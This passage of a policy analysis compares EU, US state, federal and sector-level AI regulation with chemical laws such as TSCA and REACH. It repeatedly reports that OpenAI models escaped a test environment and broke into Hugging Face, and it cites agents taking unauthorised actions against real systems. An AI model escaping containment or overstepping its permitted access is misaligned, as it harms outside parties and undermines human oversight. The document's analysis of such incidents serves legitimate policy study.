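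These duties start when a company first supplies the model in the EU. Article 2 of the *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) excludes research, testing and development before that point. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that said the exclusion made enforcement murky in this case. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

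A company can also use its own model internally without taking on the duties, provided that the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. According to *Recital 97* of the Act, this exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which should always meet their duties. But the exclusion for research and testing before release applies to all models, including those with systemic risk. REACH similarly exempts chemicals used in research. That makes sense for a chemical, which usually stays in the laboratory, but a model with an internet connection can harm outsiders before it is released.

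### Models already on the market

Makers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that the extra time was for adapting older models. TSCA, by contrast, set no deadline for its 62,000 existing chemicals to pass a review.

Developers replace models quickly, which makes even this short exemption less important. If a developer releases a new main model every six months, by August 2027 it will have released four more, all subject to the duties from the start, and few customers will still be using the exempt one. Older models also tend to be less capable, and so less dangerous in some ways, whereas an old solvent can be just as toxic as a new one.

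The exemption could last longer in practice if a developer keeps improving the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the same developer does not create a new model unless the developer starts again with a large training run.

Products built on models get a more generous exemption. If a system is already on sale when the Act's high-risk rules take effect, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The 2026 amendment makes clear that the exemption covers every identical unit. A company that sells its first hospital tool in July 2028, a month before the rules for such products begin, could go on selling the same tool for years without meeting them. Replacing the tool's ageing model with a better one might count as a significant change and end the exemption. This gives the company a reason to keep the old model, just as American companies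 had a reason to keep using old solvents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### When the weights are public

The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can disable it within minutes, but one that has published the weights cannot. The AI Office could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, and authorities could act against European companies that sell products built on the model. But copies on other people's computers would still work, including any that users had altered to remove the safeguards.

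EPA's restrictions on supplying methylene chloride to consumers relied on having few factories and warehouses to control. Regulators can't control the supply of published model weights in this way, because anyone with a copy can make more. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models, since a later order can do little about a danger the tests missed.

Under the AI Act, a maker that publishes a model's weights under a free, open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation or inform downstream developers, unless the model poses systemic risk. Even for such a model, the maker alone decides when to publish the weights.

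Publishing weights has benefits too. A hospital can run the model on its own servers without sending patient records to another company, outside researchers can examine it, and the maker cannot suddenly withdraw it from people who depend on it. A good law would probably keep those benefits for weaker models and require stronger evidence for the most capable ones, because their release is hard to reverse.

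### A hospital tool built on someone else's model

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A Dutch company uses it to build a tool that reads patient records and suggests drug doses, like the one in the first section, and a hospital buys the tool. Once all the rules apply, the duties divide roughly like this:

| Who | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Document the model, explain its limits to the Dutch company, test for systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | AI Office |
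| Dutch company | Show that the tool is accurate and safe for suggesting doses, and pass an assessment before selling it | National authorities |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, have competent staff check the suggestions, monitor the tool and report problems | National authorities |

The tool would probably count as a medical device that needs a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products under EU law. The AI Act's requirements become part of that check, so the law requires outside approval before sale, but only for the tool. National authorities would supervise the tool even if the American developer had built it, although the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also made the underlying model.

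The developer and the Dutch company must agree in writing on what information and technical access the Dutch company will get. Suppose the developer then updates the model. In the Dutch company's tests, the old version suggested a wrong dose in 2 of 1,000 cases. The new version would do so in 9, although it is better at programming. The developer does not have to test for drug doses and might never notice. The Dutch company can catch the problem only if it knows about the update and repeats its tests.

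If the model's weights are public, the Dutch company may download it without dealing with the developer. The 2026 amendment still requires a written agreement in that case, though it exempts suppliers of other open-source components. It is unclear how a small company would get a distant developer to sign one.

The Dutch company might instead adapt the developer's finished chatbot. It would then take over legal responsibility for the new system, and the developer would have to hand over documents, explain known failures and allow testing. But the developer has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Under REACH, a chemical manufacturer must explain why if it refuses on health grounds to support a customer's use. An AI developer does not have to give a reason, so it could rule out high-risk uses with a standard sentence in its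 terms of service.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the Dutch company would also become a model maker if it retrained the model with more than a third of the original computation, in this case 10^25 operations. Few companies that build medical software could afford that.

The Act does make it easier to trace problems in different products to the same model. Downstream developers can report a model's maker to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. If the makers of the dosing tool, a programming assistant and a retail chatbot all complained that the same model invents facts, the AI Office would have all three complaints. Each company would first have to work out, though, that the fault was in the model and not in its own product.

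### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models took effect before most of the rules on uses, and the 2026 amendment widened the gap:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to investigate makers and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on makers of models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
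| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Legislators postponed the last two because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points, which were due in August 2025, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Until August 2028, the Dutch company has to satisfy medical device law but not the AI Act's high-risk rules.

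The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get "their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes him saying the Act "is fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the high-risk rules were still more than a year away. By early December, the Commission had apparently not recalled a model or fined a maker.

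Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, said the Commission worked too slowly for a fast-moving technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told critics of regulation that good rules build the trust innovation needs. She said the EU would keep enforcing the Act and called for national AI safety bodies to work together more closely.

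The shortage of staff is a more practical problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the New York Times put the figure at about 40 in September. If ten companies each released three models with systemic risk a year, a staff of 40 would have about 1.3 person-years for each model, including any legal proceedings. EPA has about 320 people working on TSCA and still misses most of its deadlines. Pour Demain, a policy group, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030.

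The Commission is hiring, and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, to advise on testing. The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. More staff would help the office check models already on the market. But they would not have guaranteed an earlier warning about the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act's reporting duties generally do not cover tests on unreleased models.

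## American frontier AI laws and the bills before Congress

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws grew out of a tougher California bill that failed in 2024. In late 2026, members of Congress put forward three proposals that are stricter than the state laws.

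### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

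TSCA also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", and SB 1047 would have had much the same default outcome as the original 1976 Act. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's Attorney General would have had to go to court to dispute that judgement. The main difference is that the bill would have made developers responsible for testing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it targeted models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used for high-risk decisions. The second objection is essentially the argument for sector regulation. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*, 2025), and he asked a group of academics and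 policy experts to advise the state.

### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, does not support or oppose any particular bill. It sets out eight principles, summed up as "trust but verify". The report reasons that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should build on that expertise, make companies publish what they do, and give outsiders ways to check it. These checks include protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

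The group put publication first because developers disclosed so little and had no common practice on what to reveal about training data, security, testing before release or effects on users. The state also could not rely on the kind of evidence that medicine uses, given what the group's report calls "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". The group therefore counts predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. The Council on Environmental Quality took a similar view in 1971, when it complained that controls on discharges came too late.

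The historical comparisons come mainly from the internet, consumer products and energy. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the internet's history that early design decisions are hard to reverse, so companies should assess risks while they are still designing a system. They conclude from consumer products and energy that governments should use industry's knowledge but have an independent party verify its safety claims.

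Chemical regulation supports that conclusion, but TSCA's early notices also showed that a duty to hand over existing test results gives a company no reason to run more tests.

### What the three state laws require

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower" than SB 1047. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or require an audit. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law.

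| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same companies |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | A safety framework and similar reports |
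| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A company writes its own safety framework, which explains how the company identifies catastrophic risks, how much risk it will accept and how it secures its models. The state can sue if the company does not follow the framework. In California, developers below the revenue threshold still have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical incidents.

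Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as based on the other two laws, with the same core duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

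Until then, the states have few ways to verify what companies publish. SB 53 requires companies to say how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. California relies mostly on whistleblowers and penalties for false statements. Audits should help, but how much depends on what auditors check. One company might promise to cancel a release if its model can break into a hardened computer network, while another promises only to "consider additional safeguards". If auditors check whether each company kept its promise, the second will pass easily.

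SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU's AI Act largely leaves out. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from that use. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe substantially more likely. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under SB 53, regardless of the law's reporting deadline.

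The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the larger company $1.5 billion. A published violation could still damage a company's reputation or help someone who sues it.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 a year after it passed. They support the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules, but they want California to make sure it hears about enough serious incidents and to build up the field of independent evaluation. Changing the law's thresholds will take time because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas earlier drafts let the Attorney General update the definitions.

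### Voluntary testing in Washington

Federal testing has so far rested on agreements and presidential orders. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before and after release. Early in his second term, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump's officials played down the technology's dangers for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a change in their attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

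In June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with him on 29 September, weeks after he called warnings about AI a "hoax". Also in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In October, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

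That deadline comes from Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, who also think the administration's current approach amounts to approving models before release. If so, developers are treating a voluntary review as compulsory, probably because they want good relations with the government. That pressure may be stronger than the threat behind EPA's voluntary programme of 1998, but a president can end the arrangement as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order.

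### The attempts to override state law

The chemical industry wanted federal reform in 2016 partly to limit state laws, and AI companies have had similar reasons to want federal legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a compromise that combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Their article on the draft, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), argues for a single national framework that would protect Americans and support innovation.

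Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its three-year override of state laws made it worse than no law. Under the 2016 chemical law, states regain their power over a high-priority chemical if EPA misses its deadline. Under the draft, they would have to wait the full three years, however slowly the federal regulator worked.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering another trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws in exchange for imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block dangerous models. By early December, all three main proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

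### The three federal proposals

Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and what a developer needs before releasing one.

The FRONTIER Act began as the core safety provisions of the Obernolte and Trahan draft. They introduced it as a separate bill in July, with audits, incident reports and duties that increased with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, as saying that the bill covered "only the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte's formal support. The new version relies on independent organisations to verify developers' claims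 and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking, as under FRONTIER.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI over the break-in.

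CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals, but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that released a new main model every six months would release three in that time. However, the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

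SAFE is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. None is likely to become law in its present form soon, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

### Which are notice systems and which require approval

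The table applies the questions from the chemical laws to all six. The federal entries could change as the sponsors revise the bills, and "probably" marks points that depend on the final wording.

| | Who produces the evidence | Who must persuade whom | If the regulator does nothing | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | The state must prove a violation in court | The model can be released | No report needed unless the developer substantially changes the model, but incidents must be reported |
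| RAISE Act | The developer | The state must prove a violation | The model can be released | Probably as in California |
| SB 315 | The developer, with an outside auditor from 2028 | The state must prove a violation | The model can be released | Probably as in California, though audits may cover how the company manages them |
| FRONTIER | The developer and independent verifiers | The regulator must justify blocking a model | The model can probably be released | Probably stay available unless the regulator acts |
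| MONITOR | The developer and independent verifiers | The developer must persuade the regulator | No release | Probably stay available unless the regulator acts |
| SAFE | The developer and government evaluators | The developer must meet the standards, and the Secretary must justify a block | Probably depends on whether the developer needs a formal pass | Emergency orders could probably reach them |

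The state laws require less than TSCA, whose premanufacture notice gave EPA 90 days to object before production began. A developer in California can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the state may not learn of a danger until millions of people are using the model.

FRONTIER is closest to the 1976 notice system but adds independent checks. MONITOR is an approval system, like the version of TSCA that Senator Spong wanted in 1972. SAFE has the most demanding tests, but its default outcome may be weaker than MONITOR's, depending on the wording of the final text. If a model can be released unless the Secretary blocks it, an overworked or reluctant Secretary could let a dangerous one through by doing nothing, as EPA could with chemicals before 2016. If the developer needs a formal pass from the evaluators, SAFE is an approval system too.

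If MONITOR exempts released models, its sponsors could also require approval for major updates, so that developers do not keep updating an old model to avoid submitting a new one.

### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of disclosure think legislators do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. Ziosi and colleagues warn that "responding prematurely risks entrenching ineffective policies", but add that waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, calls required transparency "the right starting point" because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track".

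The lack of reliable tests is a problem for an approval system, which has to define what counts as passing. If the official test misses a dangerous ability, the developer's certificate falsely reassures the public. Disclosure lets companies try different methods and outsiders compare them.

Poor tests also weaken disclosure, because a developer that runs weak tests has little to disclose. SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test, so a developer that looks hard for dangerous abilities may have to publish worse results than a competitor that barely looks. Creager found that the same incentive led chemical companies to avoid the Ames test. A short list of compulsory tests would reduce that incentive, even if developers did not need approval to release a model.

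The second argument concerns innovation. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* calls SB 1047 "heavy-handed" and praises its successor for leaving room to experiment while giving the state timely data. Similar worries about cost kept compulsory testing out of TSCA. Cost is less of a concern for frontier models, because the state laws' main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. A $5 million audit would cost such a company at most 1% of its revenue, whereas tests could cost a much larger share of a minor chemical's sales.

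Critics of licensing also fear that large companies will use it to keep out competitors. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023 (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*), and it has since backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A company can also support a rule because it is sensible, and this evidence does not show which motive mattered more. But a fixed cost weighs more on a small rival. The same $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue only 0.01% of that revenue.

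Incumbents can also capture a law by weakening it. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it even harder to stop a dangerous release. Fear of capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who drafted a rule, but it does not clearly favour disclosure over approval.

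Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, takes a position between the two. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", he said in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants verifiers to compete in a market and be accountable for the results. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier if developers choose and pay their own. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning verifiers to companies.

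### The case for approval first

Supporters of approval object that disclosure leaves the final decision with the company that profits from a release. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception", Jacobs said when she and her co-sponsors announced their plans (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

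Their argument is strongest where the evidence is missing or mixed. Suppose a developer's tests cannot settle whether its model would help an amateur make a pathogen. Under SB 53, the developer can describe the tests, admit the doubt and release the model, if its own framework allows this. MONITOR would require it to satisfy the government before release. When the possible harm is rare but catastrophic, a delay of a few months may be justified to get a better answer.

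The idea predates the current bills. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The programme would have included adversarial tests and outside evaluations.

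Requiring approval works only if the regulator can review models fast enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for assessment before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If each of the five released three models a year and each review took 30 days, one team would need 450 days to review a year's releases. Two teams could manage that, but SAFE's tests of models for internal use would add many more days of work.

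When an understaffed regulator falls behind, a notice system lets models through unexamined, while an approval system holds up good models along with bad ones. Since Congress required EPA to make a finding on each new chemical, its reviews have averaged 512 days. A developer with a six-month release cycle could have two newer models ready before a review that long ended, and would press the regulator hard to approve the first without looking closely.

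SAFE's liability rule would give developers a reason to be careful even if the regulator fell behind, and it would not require agreement on the right test. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harm the part that would give other duties real consequences, but also the hardest to turn into a workable standard. Liability works best for harms like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim is known and the developer can pay. A company can lose no more than its total assets, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to guard against disasters whose damages would far exceed them.

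## Regulating AI sector by sector: prescriptions and driverless cars

The bills before Congress would regulate the companies that make frontier models, but state regulators of medicine and road transport already supervise AI products in their fields. In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI issue new prescriptions for acne, and in November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Each state relied on evidence about one product in one setting, which a test of a general-purpose model could not have provided.

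### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health, a New York company, offers an app that examines adults in Utah for acne. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app scores the acne's severity and, in about 15 minutes, produces a treatment plan and sometimes a prescription. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The app accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

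Doctors supervise the app less closely as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the three stages that the company announced:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
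- After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral. (Becker's Hospital Review describes this sample as weekly.)

Before each new stage, the app must have agreed with the doctors in 95% of cases and caused no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive existing rules for one product for a limited time, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla's waiver, set out in *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. If the state does not extend the waiver, the ordinary rules apply again. A new chemical that passed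 review under TSCA, by contrast, joined the inventory permanently.

The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. Even if one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. That is probably acceptable for skin creams, which seldom do serious harm, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The 95% target can also hide a problem in one group. If ten of the first 100 patients had dark skin, and the app chose wrongly for five of them but correctly for everyone else, it would still meet the target. Because doctors review every early case, the state can look for such patterns if it asks for results by group.

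Utah had faced opposition to an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging officials to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It offered to share data on how often the AI and the doctors agreed, and pointed out that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about the later stage, when the AI renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

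A test of the model inside such an app could show how well it answers questions about skin disease, but not which patients would sign up, whether their photographs would be clear enough, or whether a doctor would catch a mistake in time.

### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in about 15 American cities. It develops its software only for driving, so its case shows how a regulator handles a finished product but not a model that many companies share.

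On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both of Waymo's permits, for commercial service and driverless testing.

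The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that they had also done so in May, after which the DMV imposed restrictions and Waymo made corrections. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem, according to a TechCrunch report linked by KQED.

The DMV acted within six days of the Highway 101 incident, whereas EPA took ten years to issue its asbestos ban. Cars and chemicals differ in many ways, but the DMV could act faster partly because Waymo needs a permit, which the DMV can change. The order also moved the burden of proof to Waymo. It stays in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so the cars stay off the freeways if the evidence is inconclusive. Gathering that evidence may be awkward, because the order also stops driverless tests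 on freeways. Waymo will presumably have to use closed courses, simulations or cars with a human driver.

California's order applies only in that state, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market, while its cars continued to run on city streets. Outside California, it had offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt was the second of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on a single day, one of them for a fault it could not yet fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

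Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The result depends on how well the company matched the human drivers to the roads its cars use.

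That record does not show that the DMV was wrong, because cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still be more dangerous on some roads. Suppose freeways made up 5% of the miles, and human drivers had the same crash rate everywhere. If Waymo's cars crashed twice as often as humans on freeways but 90% less often on other roads, their overall rate would be 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195 of the human rate, and the company could truthfully report about 80% fewer crashes.

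Injury statistics also leave out near misses. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site. The incident would not appear in the crash figures, although three cars had driven into an area where people might have been working. Because the DMV was looking at a particular kind of road, it could take the incident into account and still leave the city service alone.

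### The argument for rules tied to uses

A regulator that knows what a product is for also knows what to test. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators of a single-purpose system can measure how well it does its job, limit the test to the inputs it will receive, and repeat the test to check the result. A general-purpose model has no single job, so evaluators give it questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and the scores are often poor predictors of how it will perform in a real workplace. Its performance there also depends on the instructions, further training and human checks that other companies add.

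Wang and colleagues also warn against deciding which systems to regulate by technical features, such as how much computing they use. A threshold high enough to catch frontier models may miss a program that spreads misinformation using little computing, yet cover a large climate model that harms nobody. Companies can also redesign a product to avoid the definition. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for inserting or changing particular genes. Some seed producers switched to chemicals or radiation that cause random mutations. The new crops had similar commercial traits and may have been just as risky, but the law didn't cover them.

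A rule about outcomes is harder to avoid in this way. The DMV's order applies to driverless cars on freeways, whatever software they run. The targets that ABC News lists for the Utah pilot don't depend on the size of Nolla's model.

Wang and colleagues would still allow rules based on technical features as a last resort, if three conditions hold: rules about uses would be impractical, the technology itself creates a severe and plausible risk, and the rules would do more good than harm. Their example is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Even then, they want regulators to examine every step between the idea and the attack. An attacker needs materials and a laboratory as well as advice, so checks on suppliers might stop the attack regardless of which model gave the advice. This approach helps less with hacking, which needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

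Some countries may have little choice but to regulate the uses of AI. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks countries without frontier developers should focus on how people deploy AI. He argues that enforcing the EU's AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international agreement can bind an American government that sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. A health ministry can license a medical app on its own territory even if it has no power over the foreign company that trained the model.

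The laws that Schwab and colleagues examined in twenty jurisdictions mostly follow this pattern. Their prohibitions on what people do with AI systems outnumber those on what the systems can do by nearly four to one, so regulators usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Leicht may be right about what these countries can achieve, but it is not enough. For instance, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training. A country can prosecute people who make such images but has no way to retrain a foreign company's model.

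### What sector regulators can miss

Some harms have no sector regulator. Financial authorities can require banks to defend their networks, but no agency licenses the people who attack them, and an attacker can pick a target in any industry. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so there was no product for a sector regulator to oversee. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten of its own test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

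Dividing oversight by sector also makes a shared fault hard to detect. Suppose 20 products in 20 fields run on one model, and a fault in it causes harm once in every 10,000 uses. After 3,000 uses of each product, any one regulator has about a 74% chance of having seen no cases. Someone who combined the reports from all 20 fields would expect to find six cases.

The newer laws on models only partly solve this. Under the AI Act, downstream developers can complain to the AI Office about a model, so the office may notice a pattern. But a 2026 comparison of the Act with California's SB 53, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. Neither law requires companies to report near misses, the kind of evidence that led the DMV to act against Waymo.

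A sector regulator may also be unable to inspect the model behind a product. The DMV can demand a fix from Waymo, which wrote the software, but Utah's agreement binds only Nolla and the state agencies. If another company supplied Nolla's model, Utah could suspend the app, but the agreement would not let the state examine how that company trained the model or stop it from changing the model.

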